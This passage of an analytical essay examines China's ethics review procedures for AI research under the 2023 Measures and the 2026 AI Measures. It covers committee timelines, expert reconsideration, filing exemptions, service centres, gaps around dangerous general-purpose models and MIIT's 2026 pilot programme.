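Provinces first had to find experts for the review panels. Sichuan asked institutions to nominate people with a senior title or a doctorate, a clean record and knowledge of ethics rules, and preferred those with review experience. Zhou, Sun and Zhou expect panels to apply uneven standards at first. They also want stricter controls on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, because they don't think the experts' self-discipline is enough.

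Article 34 allows an institution to skip expert reconsideration if the state already regulates the activity through administrative approval or a similar measure and makes ethical compliance part of that regulation. Han Kun expects this to cover clinical trials and work with human genetic resources. The institution's own committee still has to approve the project.

The 2023 Measures leave it unclear whether filing an algorithm exempts an AI company from expert reconsideration. According to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, providers of recommendation services that can influence opinion must file their algorithms within ten working days of starting the service. A company could argue that it qualifies for the exemption because filing is a regulatory measure and the same rules require ethics review. But filing comes after launch, while expert reconsideration is meant to come before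 development begins, so the exemption would leave no outside check at the earlier stage. The 2026 AI Measures, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, later listed algorithmic recommendation among the areas where filing can replace reconsideration if ethical compliance is part of the regulation.

### The news model's calendar

The news company's own seven-member committee, which is already registered, accepts the application on 1 March 2024 and places the project under item 6. The calendar below assumes that article 34 does not apply, that nobody extends a time limit, and that each body takes all the time it is allowed. It also assumes that the company and the committee pass on documents the same day, since the Measures set no limit for those steps.

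| Date | What happens | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | The committee accepts the complete file and chooses the full procedure | 10 |
| By 31 March 2024 | Five members meet and at least four vote for preliminary approval; the company applies to the province | 14, 16, 17, 26 |
| By 30 April 2024 | The province reports that its panel agrees; the committee gives final approval | 28–32 |
| By 30 May 2024 | The company registers the project on the national platform | 44 |
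| By 30 October 2024 | The committee carries out the first follow-up review | 33 |
| By 31 March 2025 | The company submits its annual reports for 2024 | 45 |

The first deadline falls on a Sunday. The Measures set deadlines in calendar days and do not extend them for weekends, so a careful committee would meet by Friday 29 March.

The calendar also allows 30 days for the committee's review and another 30 for the province's reconsideration. Article 17 could instead be read as requiring the committee's final decision within 30 days, but that would leave the province no time for its reconsideration. The emergency rules support allowing separate periods, because they expressly include reconsideration in their 72-hour limit and the ordinary rules have no such provision.

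The company may not start development before the final approval. Item 6 covers the development of a model, so seeking approval just before launch would be too late.

The registration platform's user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目 用户操作手册* (2023), describes the steps for registration. An administrator at the company creates an entry and authorises a member of the project team to fill it in. The committee adds the results of the review and the reconsideration, and the administrator checks the entry and sends it to MOST. Supervising departments can search and read the entries.

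Listed projects generally have follow-up reviews at least every six months, instead of every 12. If the company decides in August that the model should also write the headlines, the project leader must report this at once, without waiting for October. If the committee finds that the risks have changed significantly, the company needs a new review and another expert reconsideration.

The company reports on its committee's work and the progress of the listed project by 31 March 2025. In Chongqing, institutions also fill in an annual form for the science bureau, giving the numbers of full, simplified and emergency reviews, reconsiderations, appeals and meetings. The form has no space for the number of projects the committee refused.

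### A low-risk project at the same company

On the same day, the committee accepts a second application. Forty adult volunteers will read weather reports aloud so that engineers can test how well a tool transcribes regional accents. The company will use the recordings only for this test and then delete them.

The project needs a review because it involves human participants and their personal information. The chair appoints two members, who agree that the risk is no greater than in daily life, record their reasons and approve the test on 8 March. The tool is not on the reconsideration list, so the company does not apply to any government department or make a separate entry for the project on the national platform. The committee can adjust the frequency of follow-up reviews.

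If either member had worried that somebody could use the recordings to clone the volunteers' voices, the application would have gone to a full meeting with at least five members present. The 30-day limit would have counted from 1 March.

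## How to judge whether the reviews work

A review works if it changes or stops projects that would otherwise have done damage. A committee can follow the whole procedure and still approve a harmful project. The best evidence would be project plans from before and after review, but committee members have a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as which companies have a committee, who sits on it and how often it asks for changes.

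The 2026 AI Measures address several weak points of the 2023 procedure. MIIT and nine other departments issued them on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and made them public on 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. Under article 35 of the Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), the 2023 Measures still apply where the new ones have no rule. Comparing the final text with the August 2025 draft, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), shows what the drafters changed.

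### Which companies need a committee

Since "sensitive areas" is undefined, each AI company largely decides whether it needs a committee. If the rule is failing, similar companies will behave differently. For example, one maker of companion chatbots might have a committee while its competitor has decided that its work isn't sensitive.

Under the 2026 AI Measures, every institution is responsible for getting its risky AI projects reviewed, but only some need their own committee. Geopolitechs goes too far when it introduces its translation of the Measures by claiming that every university, research institute and company developing AI must now have one. Article 9 does require them to set up a committee, but "in accordance with the relevant requirements" of article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which makes a committee compulsory only for sensitive research and optional for other institutions. Article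 9 could be read as referring to article 4 only for how to set up a committee, but article 10 already covers that by referring to articles 5 to 8 for the charter, the membership and the members' duties. Article 12 also specifies where to apply if an institution has no committee, which would be odd if all of them had to have one.

The draft instead required institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee, which suggests a test based on an institution's resources rather than the risk of its research. That test might have covered a large company with harmless research but exempted a tiny start-up with a dangerous product. The final text returns to the sensitivity of the research as the test but still doesn't define it. Provinces and ministries could define it in their own detailed rules, which the draft required them to write and the final text only allows.

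The new article 2 also adds risks to human dignity to the scope and no longer lists the use of personal data as a reason for review in itself. A harmless project that uses personal data, such as the test with volunteers' voice recordings, probably still needs a review because the 2023 Measures remain in force.

### Institutions that review themselves

When a company reviews its own projects, the employees on its committee may approve whatever their employer wants to build. A committee that has passed a hundred projects without asking for any changes deserves suspicion. But a high approval rate proves little by itself, since researchers may fix their plans before they apply. A better test would be to give the same application to the company's committee and an outside one, and compare the changes each requests.

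Article 11 of the 2026 AI Measures allows such outside bodies by letting provincial authorities and ministries set up "service centres" at existing institutions. A centre reviews projects for institutions that have no committee or whose committee isn't able to do the review, and for researchers who belong to no institution. It can also offer training and advice, and a government department can entrust it with expert reconsideration. It may not review and reconsider the same project. The draft had no such ban, so a centre could have been asked to reconsider a project it had approved.

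The ban still allows a centre to advise a company on a project and then review it. Under article 14, centres "may" follow the committees' rules on attendance and expertise but don't have to. A company with a competent committee never has to use a centre. The centres are therefore likely to help small firms more than they restrain large ones, which fits MIIT's explanation, where the stress is on supporting small businesses and lowering the cost of compliance.

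Article 16 may make self-review slightly stricter. It lists the decisions a committee can make as approval, another review after changes, and refusal. Geopolitechs translates the second as approval after modification, which would let a company make the changes and go ahead, but the Chinese (修改后再审) means that the committee reviews the project again. The 2023 Measures allowed both approval after changes and another review. The new list ends with "等" ("and so on"), so a committee could argue that it may still approve a project on condition of changes.

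Applicants also get deadlines for appeals, which the 2023 Measures didn't set. They have three working days to object, and if their grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven. Appeals still go to the body that made the decision, and it has no time limit for rejecting them. Only applicants can appeal. People whom an approved system might harm can report violations through the channels that article 31 requires, but a bad decision by a properly run committee isn't necessarily a violation.

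### Whether the committee understands AI

The records of a committee without AI expertise will tend to show many questions about consent forms and none about how the developers tested the model. Article 10 now requires committees to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Article 15 gives them six criteria. The right-hand column below applies these criteria to an invented case, a food delivery company's model that assigns orders to couriers and sets their time limits.

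| Criterion | What the committee considers | A question about the courier model |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, balance of risks and benefits | Do faster deliveries justify more dangerous riding? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data, design, measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does the model cut the time limits whenever couriers speed up? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness in extreme conditions, users' ability to intervene, monitoring and emergency plans | Can a dispatcher extend every time limit when a storm begins? |
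| Transparency and explainability | Reasonable disclosure of purpose, logic and risks, technical means of explanation | Can couriers find out why they get fewer orders? |
| Traceable responsibility | Logs for data, algorithms, models and systems, staff qualifications | Can the company reconstruct who changed the time limits, and when? |
| Privacy | Protection of data during collection, storage, processing and use | Does the company track couriers after their shift? |

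None of the draft's five criteria covered privacy, and one covered both human well-being and staff qualifications. But the draft called for records good enough to identify the responsible party when something went wrong. The final text calls for a traceable system without mentioning that purpose.

The criteria give a committee questions to ask but no standard for judging the answers. The courier company could explain its model in one vague sentence in the app and call this reasonable disclosure. In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about technology ethics in general. According to 刘垠's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Jiang said the field has enough consensus but too little action, and that its principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures.

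Jiang was speaking at the first annual meeting of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会), founded on 27 November at Fudan University in Shanghai, more than four years after the 2022 Opinions called for such a society. According to 温竞华 and 樊相龙's Xinhua report, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), it plans to work on norms and standards, give professional advice and train people. This work could produce some of the missing measures. The society seems less suited to criticising the system from outside, because its supervising body, the China Association for Science and Technology, helped issue the 2023 Measures.

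MOST's ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, issued on 30 November 2026, are more specific in places. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a prominent mark identifying them as robots and should not misleadingly imitate human identity. People must be able to suspend, adjust or terminate their operation when necessary. A committee can check for a mark or a working stop button in minutes. Under the guidelines, robots for elderly people should also avoid "over-reliance" and emotional manipulation, but a committee will find this much harder to judge, since Xinhua's summary gives no measure for either.

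### What medical committees can and can't tell us

The most detailed evidence on Chinese ethics committees comes from medicine. *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China* (Wu and Kong, 2023) collected findings from several hospitals. At one, 54.1 per cent of the 678 clinical research consent forms examined broke the rules, for example by leaving out risks or compensation. The committee of a provincial hospital received 184 reports of departures from approved trial plans in one year, 29 of them major, such as wrong doses or the inclusion of ineligible patients.

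The consent forms are the stronger evidence, because a committee could have found their faults by reading them. The 184 reports are ambiguous. They show that trials departed from their plans, but also that researchers told the committee, and a hospital with no reports might have a committee that nobody informs. We also can't calculate a rate of violations from the figure without the number of trials or patients.

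In August 2026 Liu Junrong, who heads a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said that the ability of ethics committees still varied widely. In 张帆's *AI与伦理* (2026), a collection of experts' views from a medical ethics conference, Liu advised committees that lack a specialist to bring in an independent adviser. Liu also warned against using mutual recognition of reviews as a reason to skip review. A leading hospital may be able to control a treatment's risks when a weaker hospital can't. The same problem could arise with AI, because article 18 lets partner institutions recognise each other's reviews. For example, a bank may have good safeguards for the customers on whom it tests a lending model, while its partner has none.

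These findings suggest a way to measure how well committees review AI, though none of them measures it. An inspector could take a random sample of approved AI projects, check whether the files contain the risk assessments and emergency plans that the rules require, and see whether the developers followed them.

Software may help with the first part. In July 2026 developers launched version 2.0 of 一鉴, an AI system for ethics reviews, and extended it to AI projects, mainly medical ones, according to CCTV's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026). In 张帆's collection, Liu Yao, who runs the research office of a hospital in Hefei, says such tools can detect, for example, that a research plan lists 20 participants but the consent form lists 200. Liu Yao would still leave it to the committee to weigh risks and benefits. Such a tool could make files tidier without improving the decisions, so neat paperwork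 will become weaker evidence of a careful review.

### Filing in place of reconsideration

Under Article 26, registration, filing or official approval can replace expert reconsideration in areas such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, if the rules for those areas cover ethics. The company's committee or a service centre must still review the project. MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

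The reconsideration list now consists of the three AI items from 2023, which cover human-machine systems, influence over public opinion and autonomous decisions. Most systems that can mobilise public opinion recommend or generate content, so they already fall under the internet rules. If the authorities treat filing under those rules as covering ethics, few of these systems will ever reach an expert panel, and much of the list could go unused.

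Much therefore depends on what officials examine during filing. Geopolitechs states that the new system requires companies to submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement. Article 26 sets a condition for the exemption but doesn't specify who decides whether a filing procedure meets it. One could test the exemption by comparing the questions in a filing form with the six criteria above. A form with questions only about illegal content would not replace a panel that asks about exploitation or emergency plans.

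### General-purpose models with dangerous capabilities

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The list has no item for this ability. The model doesn't merge with a human body, and a model that only answers questions is hardly an automated decision system, even if its answers are very harmful. If an agent built on the model ran laboratory equipment by itself, the item on autonomous decisions could apply.

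The list covers general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities only incidentally. A chatbot open to the public might fall under the item on public opinion. That would bring it before an expert panel for a reason unrelated to pathogens, and article 26 might then exempt it from that review.

The company still needs an ordinary review, because article 2 covers risks to life and health. But the application file has become weaker on misuse. The draft required an assessment of the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final version requires an assessment of the risks from the technology's expected application (预期应用). A company that expects its model to tutor chemistry students could complete the file without considering that someone might use it to make poison, unless the committee asked.

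The controllability criterion doesn't solve this problem. Reviewers use it to check whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system, which helps if the system malfunctions, but a malicious user's control is part of the danger. The committee has a clearer basis for acting if somebody discovers the ability after approval, because the project leader must then report the change in risk and the committee can suspend the work.

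MIIT and MOST can add items to the list at any time under article 21. An item based on what a model can do, whatever its intended use, would cover the case directly.

### What the public can find out

Outsiders can't easily judge the reviews if they can't see the results. Article 30 requires MOST and the other departments to share AI data from the national registration platform with each other, but no article requires them to publish any of it.

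Neither MIIT's explanation nor Xinhua's reports on the Measures and the pilot programme give the number of registered AI committees, reviewed or refused projects, or penalties. They also mention no survey of committees at companies or universities. A count of committees would at least show how many institutions consider their research sensitive. Data on refusals and required changes would reveal more about the quality of review.

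Published penalties would also help show whether the reviews work, though their absence could mean either that institutions comply or that nobody checks. Article 32 refers violations to the cybersecurity, data security, personal information and science laws, while the draft named only the science law. The article creates no fine of its own, so it is still hard to fine anyone just for skipping a review.

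MIIT is now best placed to publish such figures. MOST still coordinates science ethics overall, but article 29 makes MIIT, together with other departments, responsible for AI ethics. MIIT also promotes the industry, and the two tasks can conflict when a review would delay an important product. In its explanation, MIIT treats ethics governance as a means of securing high-quality industrial development.

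MIIT's pilot programme is the first organised test of the new rules. The ministry announced it on 9 May 2026 for provinces and equivalent regions that already host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the details in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Each province was to nominate one or two cities for a trial from 1 June to 30 November. The cities were to review real AI projects, send institutions without a committee to a local review centre, and try out certification of companies' ethics management. The programme also aimed to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics risk cases.

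Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects during the pilot and use the lessons to update the reconsideration list. Three cases are enough to show whether a panel can meet its 30-day limit, but far too few to show how often company committees miss a serious risk.

On 26 August, the MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews and provide services, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The article names no city and gives no results. The trial period has since ended, and the cities must now submit summary reports. MIIT will reward regions that perform well with publicity, favourable policies and funding. This gives cities a reason to take part seriously, but also to leave out their failures, unless MIIT gives credit for finding them. The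 most useful summary report would describe the projects that committees changed or refused, the reasons, and any case in which an expert panel disagreed with a committee's approval.
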